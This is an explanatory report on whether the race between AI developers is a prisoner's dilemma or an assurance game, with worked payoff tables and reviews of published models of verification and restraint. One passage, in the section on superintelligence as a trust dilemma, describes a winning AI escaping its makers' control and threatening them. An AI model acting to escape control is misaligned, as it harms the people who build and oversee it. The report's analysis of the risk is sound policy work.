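# Whether checkable safety evidence would let rival AI developers slow down

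## What does it mean to call AI development an assurance game?

In an assurance game, each of two parties prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to push ahead if the other pushes ahead. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Several people who study or take part in the competition to build the most capable AI systems describe it in roughly these terms. If they are right, developers race without wanting to, because none of them can be sure the others will hold back, and better information about the others might be enough to slow them down.

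The competitors are companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and several developers in China. Governments also have a stake, because they have reason to fear that a rival state could turn advanced AI into a decisive military advantage. Some analyses, such as Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), treat only the United States and China as the players. The same reasoning applies whether the players are companies or states. Each player chooses between *restraint*, which means developing more slowly or more carefully than it could and giving up some competitive position, and *racing*, which means developing as fast as it can and giving up some safety.

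Some AI developers' statements about themselves fit the description of an assurance game. Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports a pause only if it comes with a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Amodei had already called for a slower pace in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed. But Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, found it hard to imagine companies restraining themselves while unsure of their competitors.

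Amodei's condition contains two preferences: to freeze if the others freeze, and to keep running if they keep running. A developer with both preferences is in an assurance game. But a developer with only the second would also have good reason to make the same speech, since it too gains when its rivals stop. So the speech does not settle the important question of which game the developers are in.

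### The two games

The usual alternative is the prisoner's dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get a token sentence. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

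If both players restrain, each gets R, and if both race, each gets P. If only one races, the racer gets T and its restrained rival gets S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry defines the game by the condition T > R > P > S. Racing is then the better choice whether the rival restrains (T > R) or races (P > S). An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both race.

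An assurance game reverses one inequality of the prisoner's dilemma, so that mutual restraint is worth more to a developer than racing past a restrained rival (R > T). The other two inequalities, R > P and P > S, still hold. Mutual restraint then becomes a second equilibrium alongside mutual racing, because each developer does best by matching its rival.

The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of two hunters who can bring down a stag together, though either can desert to catch a hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) values a hare at 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share in the stag at 4, and hunting stag alone at 0. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to stay or desert expects only 2 from hunting stag, so the hare is the better choice. Staying makes sense only if the hunter thinks the partner is at least 75 percent likely to stay too.

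That percentage has no counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can work out the best move from its own payoffs alone. In an assurance game, the best move depends largely on the rival's intentions. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied the stag hunt to states and their weapons, and gave several reasons why a hunter might doubt a partner who also prefers stag. The partner might not understand the situation, might lose self-control at the sight of a rabbit, or might distrust some third hunter. Voicing the doubt makes desertion more likely, because the others now expect the doubter to desert and have more reason to desert first. A race can start this way even when all the parties would have preferred restraint.

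People can easily misjudge which game they are in because they tend to overlook the outcome in which neither side acts. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compares the cases in which only Britain builds, only Russia builds, and both build, and concludes that Britain does better by building. It omits the case in which neither builds, which would have left the two powers in the same balance without the expense. Without a value for that case, nobody could tell whether Britain faced a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

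### A worked example

The following numbers are this report's own illustration, not estimates. Two developers compete to be first to build a very powerful AI system. Arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 0. If both show restraint, or both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the other still wins with probability 0.2. If the winner raced, *both* developers suffer an expected harm c, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be for them. A winner that showed restraint causes no harm.

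Suppose the harm c is 5. If both developers restrain, each expects half the prize of 10, which is 5. If both race, each expects the same 5 but is certain to suffer the harm, which leaves 0. A lone racer wins with probability 0.8, which is worth 8, but suffers the harm whenever it wins, so it expects 8 − 0.8 × 5 = 4. Its restrained rival wins with probability 0.2, which is worth 2, and suffers the same harm whenever the racer wins, so it expects 2 − 4 = −2.

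| Payoffs at c = 5 (own, rival's) | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

AI development is an assurance game when each developer does best by matching its rival, and both prefer mutual restraint to a race. In the payoffs used here, a developer gets 5 from restraint and 4 from racing if its rival is restrained, but −2 from restraint and 0 from racing if its rival races.

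Whether a developer should restrain depends on the probability p that its rival will. The expected payoff is 5p − 2(1 − p) from restraint and 4p from racing, and the two are equal at p = 2/3. This is the *trust threshold*, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is a developer's own best choice. Compared with racing, restraint gains 1 if the rival also restrains and loses 2 if the rival races, so the odds that the rival restrains must be at least two to one. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts p at one half, should race. Game theorists would call racing the *risk-dominant* equilibrium here, even though both developers prefer the one in which both restrain.

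Which game the developers are playing depends on the size of the harm, c. Whatever the rival does, racing instead of restraining raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.3, which is worth 3. The expected harm that racing adds depends on the rival. Against a restrained rival, racing raises the chance that a racer wins from zero to 0.8. This adds 0.8c in expected harm, so restraint is better once c exceeds 3.75. Against a racing rival, most of the danger is already there, and racing only removes the 0.2 chance that the careful developer wins and nobody gets hurt. This adds 0.2c, so restraint is better only once c exceeds 15.

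| Harm c | Both restrain | Lone racer | Its restrained rival | Both race | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5.6 | −0.4 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | None: racing is always best |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −2 | 0 | Assurance game | 2/3 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | −6 | −5 | Assurance game | 1/6 |
| 20 | 5 | −8 | −14 | −15 | Restraint is always best | None needed |

If the harm c is above 0 but below 3.75, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 3.75 and 15 they are in an assurance game. Above 15, each does best to restrain even if it is certain that the other is racing. In the assurance game, the trust threshold is 5/c − 1/3, which falls from 1 at c = 3.75 to one half at c = 6 and 0 at c = 15. A developer near the bottom of this range must be nearly certain that its rival will restrain before it does the same, while near the top a fairly small chance is enough.

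The value of c combines the chance of a disaster with its size. If racing carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, the middle range covers disasters between 3.75 and 15 times as bad for the developer as winning is good. Different figures for the prize or the head start would shift these boundaries, and these figures are chosen in quite different ways across published models of the AI race.

Real developers also have more than one rival. Skyrms, following Hume, observes that a stag hunt gets harder as more hunters join, if a single deserter can spoil it. If the threshold stays at 2/3, a developer with one rival must think that rival at least 67 percent likely to restrain. With five rivals who decide independently, any one of whom can ruin the benefit of restraint, it must think each of them about 92 percent likely to restrain.

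### What evidence could show

Promises are a poor way to reach such thresholds because a developer that intends to race can make them too. *Checkable evidence* is evidence that a distrustful rival, or an inspector it accepts, can test without relying on the developer's word. It might concern a rival's conduct, a system's safety or its danger, and these affect different numbers in the example.

*Verified restraint* is checkable evidence that a rival is developing no faster than it says. It raises p, the probability of the rival's restraint, without changing any payoff. Katzke and Futerman make the same distinction for treaties between states, where a binding commitment changes what a player stands to gain, while verification gives each side confidence in the other. At c = 5, evidence that raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 switches the better choice from racing to restraint. At c = 3, racing remains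 the better choice despite the same evidence, because even a developer certain of its rival's restraint would get 5.6 from racing and 5 from restraint.

The contrast is greatest when one developer moves first and the other sees its choice. At c = 5, the first developer can safely restrain because the second will then restrain too, getting 5 instead of the 4 it would get by racing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the stag hunt played in turns presents few issues of interest for this reason. The prisoner's dilemma is still a dilemma when played in turns. At c = 3, the second developer would respond to restraint by racing, so the first races from the start because it expects 2 from racing and −0.4 from restraining.

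Checking has limits even in the favourable case. An inspection may find that the rival is racing, which would lower p and speed up the race. A clean result shows only that the rival is not racing now. Jervis pointed out that leaders who sincerely accept the status quo cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to go on accepting it.

*Verified safety* is checkable evidence that a given system, or a way of building systems, does what its developers intend. This evidence lowers c, the harm from racing, if it covers systems that a racing developer would build. If two developers learn that c is 3 rather than 5, that is good news, but it also moves them from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

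Evidence about the *careful* way of building systems has a different effect. The example generously assumes that a restrained winner does no harm. If that winner also has an expected harm d, the choice between restraint and racing depends only on the gap, c − d. Proof that careful development is safe lowers d, which widens the gap and favours restraint, while proof that fast development is safe lowers c and narrows the gap. "This AI is safe" could refer to either kind of development, so anyone who hopes that safety evidence will slow the race has to say which they mean.

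*Demonstrated danger* is checkable evidence that a system, or a way of building systems, could cause catastrophic harm. It raises c. In the example, each extra unit of harm lowers the payoff by 0.8 for a lone racer and for its restrained rival, and by 1 for each of two racers. Two restrained developers lose nothing. Racing therefore becomes less attractive relative to restraint, whether or not the rival races. Demonstrated danger lowers the gain from exploiting the other side and makes mutual racing worse, which are two of the changes that Jervis thought would make cooperation more likely. Raising c from 5 to 10 cuts the trust threshold from 2/3 to 1/6, even if neither developer learns anything about the other's conduct.

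But each developer acts on its own estimate of c. Suppose one puts the harm at 5 and the other at 3. The second races whatever its rival does, because by its own estimate it is in a prisoner's dilemma. The first would show restraint if its rival did, but if it knows what the second believes, it expects a race and joins in. For the evidence to help them both, the danger would have to be *common knowledge*, meaning that each developer knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on. A frightening result that one company finds and keeps private can change that company's estimate of c, but it gives the company no reason to think that its rival has changed course.

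## Is the AI race an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma?

The answer depends on what a developer would do if it knew that its rival was holding back. It would still race in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game it would hold back too. Public arguments about the AI race often concern a different case, in which the rival is racing. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for limiting the pace of AI development. They said competition was too fierce for any company to slow down alone. This claim fits both games, because a company that slows down alone loses out in either. *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 relaying a report by the US news outlet Axios, nevertheless called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma.

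### The RAND model

Whether a developer would race past a restrained rival depends on how the prize compares with the harm. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) expressed this comparison in a few symbols. Two countries each choose between restraint (a baseline pace) and racing (an accelerated pace that gives up some risk mitigation). They choose once, at the same time, without seeing each other's choice.

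In one model of the AI race, two countries each choose whether to race or show restraint. Exactly one will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that develops it receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, which is also positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If even one country races, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse, war and other catastrophes.

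| Own expected payoff | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Race** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If its rival holds back, a country that races raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but racing also causes the loss c, which nobody would otherwise suffer. Racing is the better reply only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

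If the rival races, racing raises a developer's chance of coming first from x to 0.5, which is worth the same amount. This time it adds no loss, because the rival's racing already imposes c on both of them. Racing is therefore always the best reply to a rival that races.

Summaries of the study quote the correct condition for a prisoner's dilemma, (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The study's appendix confuses the roles of its inequalities, but its algebra supports this condition. When c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both countries prefer mutual restraint.

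In their introduction, Abraham and colleagues describe the test more loosely, as a comparison between the cost of acceleration and the first-mover advantage. That makes restraint sound harder than it is in their model. Since x cannot be less than zero, racing adds at most 0.5 to a country's chance of winning, so any cost above half the gap between first and second place is enough to make the race an assurance game.

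The model also implies a threshold for how likely the rival's restraint must be before restraint is a developer's better choice. Let g stand for (0.5 − x)(A − B), the value of the extra chance of winning. Racing gains the developer g whatever the rival does, and loses it c only if the rival would have restrained itself. If the rival restrains itself with probability p, restraint is the better choice when pc is greater than g, so the threshold is g/c. If A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.2, then g is 3, and the threshold is 30 percent when c is 10 and 60 percent when c is 5. When c is 2, the threshold is 150 percent, which no amount of evidence can reach.

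Verification alone therefore cannot produce restraint in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. If racing costs 2, a country gains 3 − 2 = 1 by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. Restraint requires different payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would be enough. So would an agreement that the winner gives 2 of its 10 to the loser, which would cut the gap between them to 6 and g to 1.8, below the cost of 2. Repeated play can also create a penalty if each side notices when the other speeds up.

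Abraham and colleagues list many limits to their model, including that it has just two countries, which are identical and agree about the risks. An especially important assumption here is that the harm from racing is the same whether one country races or both do, and that it occurs even if the careful country wins. So once a rival is racing, a country's restraint makes nobody safer. If a careful winner could avoid the disaster, as in the worked example, restraint might be worthwhile even without trust.

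### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

RAND's model doesn't specify the size of c. Katzke and Futerman argue that it must be large, starting from two assumptions made by people who want to race. One is that the first state to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is dangerous for three reasons.

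One danger of racing is war between great powers. A decisive military advantage would have to include a way around the other side's nuclear deterrent. A rival that saw this coming might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. A racing state could avoid this danger if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then it would have no rival to race against. It could try to hide the project, but the project's size would make that hard. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

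Another danger is that the winner loses control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it would be worse and more likely if the AI gave the winner a decisive advantage. A system able to overpower the world's armies would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. An advantage of that size would probably require very rapid progress, since rivals could keep up with slow progress. Rapid progress would leave little time to develop methods of control.

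The remaining danger is to liberal democracy. The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A race would increase this danger because developers would work quickly and in secret, with little public oversight.

Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. They therefore call the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its restrained rival gets 0. (Their published table swaps the last two figures, but the text makes the meaning clear.) If p is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better once p exceeds a trust threshold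 of only 1/9. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

The low threshold comes from the 10, which is an illustration, not an estimate. Another of the paper's examples gives a very different result. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of human extinction, and that if it does not build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. It regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, so if it cares only about survival, it would build. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too.

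If the risks of war and loss of control raised the total risk of ruin from racing to 50 percent, the threshold would fall from 90 percent to 50 percent. Making extinction worse would not lower it, because the state already ranks defeat as low as extinction. Katzke and Futerman's case therefore depends on the probability of war and loss of control as well as their severity.

### When nobody builds

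In the RAND model, even restrained countries develop AGI. The calculation is simpler if restraint means not building at all. Suppose winning is worth W, a disaster is worth −D, and anyone who builds has a probability q of causing one. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. A country that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10 percent turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The threshold falls to 1 percent if a disaster is 99 times as bad.

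This condition does not depend on the cost of coming second, because a country whose rival has stopped is in no danger of coming second. So the fear of losing to China, however strong, cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

That fear raises the trust threshold. Let W be 1, D be 9 and the risk be 20 percent. If losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, a country should refrain from building when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will refrain. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be at least 71 percent sure. People who say that the other side's victory would be intolerable have a good reason to demand more evidence that the rival will refrain, but they have not shown that restraint is irrational.

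In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In their model, a state can pause to make its systems as safe as possible, or race and face a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. The other quantities are one state's lead over the other, the share of the benefit that the loser misses, and how uncertain the technology makes the outcome.

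Each row below gives the range, calculated from their formulas, in which two equally capable states are in an assurance game.

| Circumstances | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best even against a racer if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent of the benefit, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

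In this model, a state can hold back even if it doesn't trust its rival, because the winner's own choice determines the risk. A state that pauses still has some chance of winning safely. Greater uncertainty encourages restraint because cutting corners then does less to help a state win.

When one state has a lead, it can happen that neither mutual pausing nor mutual racing, the two equilibria of the assurance game, is an equilibrium. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states chose the same policy. If the winner takes all and uncertainty is low, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader does best to pause and the follower does best to race, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". Proof that the leader was pausing would not slow the follower, which would already expect the leader to pause.

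The boundaries seem low, since human extinction is surely more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, but they depend on the 15 percent risk. In the model, a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. If a government instead expected the same gain in speed at a risk of only 1 percent, C would have to be above about 38 before it would match its rival's pause, assuming equal rivals, a winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty.

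*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the model by the same researchers, accepts that the threshold has probably not been crossed, because current investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still see more to gain from racing. It argues that the perceived danger is growing, and cites open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international declaration at Bletchley Park. These show concern, but they are little evidence of how much military or economic advantage a government would give up because of it.

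### The case for the prisoner's dilemma

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer has reason to speed up even when its rivals have slowed down. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that companies do, because the market rewards the first to arrive with users, data and talented staff, and latecomers may never catch up. A company whose rivals slow down therefore does better by racing, as long as the advantage is larger than the extra harm it expects to suffer.

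*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about states. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. More capability always increases security under this definition, so a state should race whatever its opponent does. The paper justifies the definition by treating defeat by a stronger opponent as an immediate threat and badly controlled AI as a future one. Leaders may well think this way, but the definition leaves out the harm a disaster would do, so it doesn't establish that they would be right to race if they took that harm seriously.

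There may be no dilemma if developers think the danger is small enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which a player gets 2.4 per round for being unsafe alone and 0.6 for being safe alone, while each player gets 2 if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe. Without the risk of a disaster, this is what game theorists call *Deadlock*, because both players do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. The players do better over the whole game by both being safe only if the maximum risk to an unsafe player is above about 13 percent. Developers who think the risk is well below such a level might see a joint slowdown as a loss for everyone.

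Other people might accept a high risk because they cannot bear to lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The warning compares this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". As the earlier calculation shows, hatred of defeat alone does not make a leader race against a rival that is certain to stop. But a leader with this attitude would need to be nearly certain that the rival would stop, and so might behave like a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

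The people who decide may also have different interests from the people who bear the risk. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a danger would be a disaster for most citizens, but it might attract whoever expected to hold the power. An ageing executive might hope that superintelligence would extend their life. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also points to companies' pursuit of profit, people's tendency to persuade themselves that what benefits them is right, and a few people who would welcome AI replacing humanity. For such decision-makers, the prize is larger, or the harm smaller, than for their country.

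Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues, more radically, that even an enormous harm would not stop the race. Two players compete to be first to deploy AGI, which costs I. Deployment succeeds with probability π, giving the first player a prize V, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms *each* player by D. If the winner takes everything, the first player expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

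Suppose π is 0.8, V is 3, D is 20 and I is 1. The first player to deploy expects a payoff of −2.6 and the other expects −4, so each hurries to deploy even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as D grows.

The algebra is right, but it compares deploying with letting the rival deploy. In the RAND model, the shared cost also makes no difference to a country whose rival is already racing. Like the British railway memorandum of 1903, Tan's calculation omits the case in which neither side acts. Both players would then get 0, which is better than −2.6.

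Tan leaves this case out because the model begins with a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. The disagreement with Abraham and colleagues is therefore mostly about the factual question of whether developers that are already racing would stop if they knew that the others would. As evidence that they would not, Tan observes that the race between China and the United States sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning of catastrophe. But leaders who did not believe the experts, or who did not trust each other, would also have sped up.

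Tan also describes a more serious problem for restraint. Suppose one developer thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. With D at 20, this belief adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the value of deploying first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium grows with the size of the possible disaster, so evidence that AI is dangerous could speed up a developer that expects its rivals to carry on and believes it is the careful one.

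### Who bears the harm

Most of these disagreements are about how large the harm is and how much of it falls on the developer that causes it. *The Selfish Moratorium* contrasts ordinary weapons, which mainly hurt the enemy, with an uncontrolled superintelligence, which would threaten the state that built it as much as any other. A developer that would endanger itself by racing may not want to overtake a rival that holds back, but if the harm falls mostly on other people, the race is still a prisoner's dilemma.

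The size of the prize is also in dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of a race think, and conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. A smaller prize by itself weakens the temptation to race, but it is hard to reconcile with Katzke and Futerman's argument that the danger is so great because the advantage is decisive. If superintelligence brought only modest advantages, there might be less risk of war and less power to lose control of. The incentive to race depends on the ratio of prize to harm, and both could fall together.

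### Companies and states

A company and its government can be in different games even when they face the same technology. In the RAND model, suppose g is 3 for both of them and racing would do the country 10 units of harm, but the company would bear only a fifth of it because the rest would fall on the public. The government is then in an assurance game with a trust threshold of 30 percent, while the company bears 2 units of harm and is in a prisoner's dilemma. This difference disappears for human extinction, since executives would die along with everyone else. It matters more for disasters that a company could survive, such as a large cyberattack carried out with its model.

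Companies also earn money during the race. Abraham and colleagues extended their model to a series of rounds, in which each country keeps to one pace until somebody develops AGI. If each round has a 90 percent chance of ending without AGI, a country can expect nine rounds of income along the way. Suppose racing past a restrained rival brings in 0.5 more per round than mutual restraint does. Over nine rounds this adds 4.5 to the temptation to race, so the cost c would have to be above 7.5, instead of 3, for mutual restraint to hold. The RAND study was about countries, but this applies especially to a company that needs revenue to pay for its next model. In September 2026, an analysis in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* judged that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, even though the companies' leaders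 were asking for one.

Governments can change the companies' incentives. A law that made every American developer slow down would remove the gain from racing past a domestic rival, and liability for disasters would make each company bear more of the harm. But a government that wants to win the race has little reason to do either. In September 2026, Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* described leading developers asking for more time to make their systems safe, while President Trump saw a slowdown as a threat to America's lead over China. An American company might be willing to slow down if its domestic rivals did, but face opposition from its own government.

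It is also unclear whether the two governments are playing the same game. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and note that much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race comes from the American technology industry. Even the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

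Public behaviour is weak evidence of what a government would do in secret or in a few years. But if China is not racing now, American leaders who assume that it is may be underestimating the chance of Chinese restraint. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could feel compelled to race if the belief in a race takes hold. China's acceleration would then seem to confirm the American fears that helped cause it.

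## Do safety claims that nobody can check push rivals to race?

Careful developers and developers that cut corners will both say their new models are safe, so a rival that cannot tell them apart learns almost nothing from the claim. It keeps its earlier beliefs, and a suspicious rival stays suspicious. Such claims do not create the fear behind a race, but they cannot remove it either.

Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful developers always call their models safe, and careless ones do so nine times out of ten. Hearing the claim raises the rival's estimate that the developer is careful only from 50 to 53 percent. If the developer instead passed an inspection that every careful developer passes but only one in ten careless developers does, the estimate would rise to 91 percent. The outside tests now in use are much worse at telling the two apart.

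### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the hearer cannot check it. Cheap talk can be useful when the speaker has no reason to mislead. For example, if two friends want to spend the evening together and one says she is going to the ballet, the other can believe her because she gains nothing by sending him to the wrong place.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate can be uninformative in a stag hunt, and *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this argument. In Aumann's game, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 7 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 8 and leaves the other with 0. A player who has decided to defect still wants the other to cooperate, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She therefore has a good reason to promise cooperation, just as an honest player does,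 so the other player can't infer from the promise what she will do.

In the worked example, too, when the harm c is 5, a developer that intends to race would call for everyone to slow down, because it expects a payoff of 4 if its rival holds back and 0 if its rival races.

### Two estimates of harm

A developer's staff have tested their own model and know which results worried them, but they mostly have to take a rival's word about its model. So each developer may rate its own system as much safer than the other's, even without vanity.

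In the worked example, a racing winner does the same harm whoever it is. Now suppose each developer expects harm *a* = 2 if it races and wins, and harm *b* = 10 if its rival races and wins. If the rival restrains, racing is worth 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 6.4. If both race, each wins half the time, so racing is worth 5 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −1. Restraining while the rival races is worth 2 − 0.8 × 10 = −6.

| Own expected payoff (a = 2, b = 10) | Rival restrains | Rival races |
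|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 5 | −6 |
| **Race** | 6.4 | −1 |

Racing is better for each developer whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each expects −1 when both race, although each could have had 5 if both slowed down. If they had agreed that both systems carried a harm of 6, the average of 2 and 10, they would have been in an assurance game with a trust threshold of one half. Developers can be just as worried about AI development overall and still race, because each thinks the other's system is more dangerous than its own.

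Here, developers race more because they trust their own systems than because they distrust their rivals'. If the rival restrains, it never uses its dangerous way of working, so *b* has no effect, and racing is better whenever *a* is below 3.75. In that range, no assurance about the rival would help. Even if each developer believed that the other's harm was also 2, racing would still be worth 1.4 more than restraint if the rival restrains and 2.6 more if it races.

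Distrust matters for a developer that is already worried about its own system. When *a* is 5, the developer is in an assurance game, and how much it must trust its rival before slowing down depends on how much it fears the rival's system.

| Own harm a | Rival's harm b | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 67 percent |
| 5 | 10 | 78 percent |
| 5 | 20 | 87 percent |

The threshold rises because a developer that holds back makes its rival more likely to win, and the worse that outcome looks, the more the developer stands to lose by wrongly trusting its rival. Tan's "saviour premium" comes from the same fear of a rival winning. That fear also gives a racing developer a motive to call its system safe whether or not it is, since a less frightened rival has less reason to race.

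### How small doubts spread

Jervis traced much of the mistrust between states to two failures of empathy. Leaders do not see that their own weapons frighten other countries, so they do not consider that other countries may be arming out of fear. He quotes a 1949 exchange in which Senator Tom Connally and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that the NATO treaty could worry only a country that was planning an attack. Anyone who reasons this way will treat an objection to the treaty as evidence of a planned attack. Likewise, a developer that thinks its own good intentions are obvious will assume that a rival is speeding up out of ambition and overlook the possibility that the rival is afraid.

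It is also possible to underestimate a rival's hostility. Jervis thought that the British treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War. Assuming that rivals mean well is therefore no substitute for evidence.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled the spiral of mistrust mathematically, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) restate his model simply in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. Each player is either "normal", with the preferences of an assurance game, or "bad", meaning it always takes the aggressive action. With the worked example's payoffs at c = 5, two normal developers can both show restraint only if each thinks the chance that the other is bad is at most one third.

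A developer that everyone trusts can still start a race if it can't check on its rival. Suppose everyone knows that developer A is normal, but A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that developer B is bad, so A will race. B knows about A's doubt and will race too, even if B is normal and has never doubted A.

The doubts can start well below 40 percent. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that an arms race can be certain even when almost nobody wants one, if players differ in how reluctant they are to arm and each knows only its own reluctance. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a simpler version that readers can work through by hand.

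Suppose each developer that races suffers a private loss, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Racing past a restrained rival also gains it 1, while a developer that holds back as its rival races loses 12. The 10 percent of developers whose private loss is below 1 race whatever their rival does. A developer with a private loss of 2 would hold back if it were sure its rival would too, but it isn't sure. If it holds back, it has a 10 percent chance of losing 12, which is an expected loss of 1.2. If it races, it loses 2 but gains 1 nine times out of ten, which is an expected loss of 1.1. So it races too, as does every developer with a private loss below 2.1.

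Now 21 percent of developers will race, and every developer can work that out. The added danger leads those with costs up to 3.3 to race too, which adds more danger and draws in others. The share that races rises from 21 percent to 33, 46, 61, 77 and 95 percent, and then to everyone, even though nine in ten developers would have been content to hold back if their rival did.

A group of developers that held back even when they expected the rival to race would stop the spiral. If the loss from being overtaken were 8 instead of 12, developers whose cost of racing is above 8 would hold back, and the share that races would settle at one third. The spiral therefore depends on how bad it is to be overtaken, which a developer overestimates if it underrates its rival's safety work.

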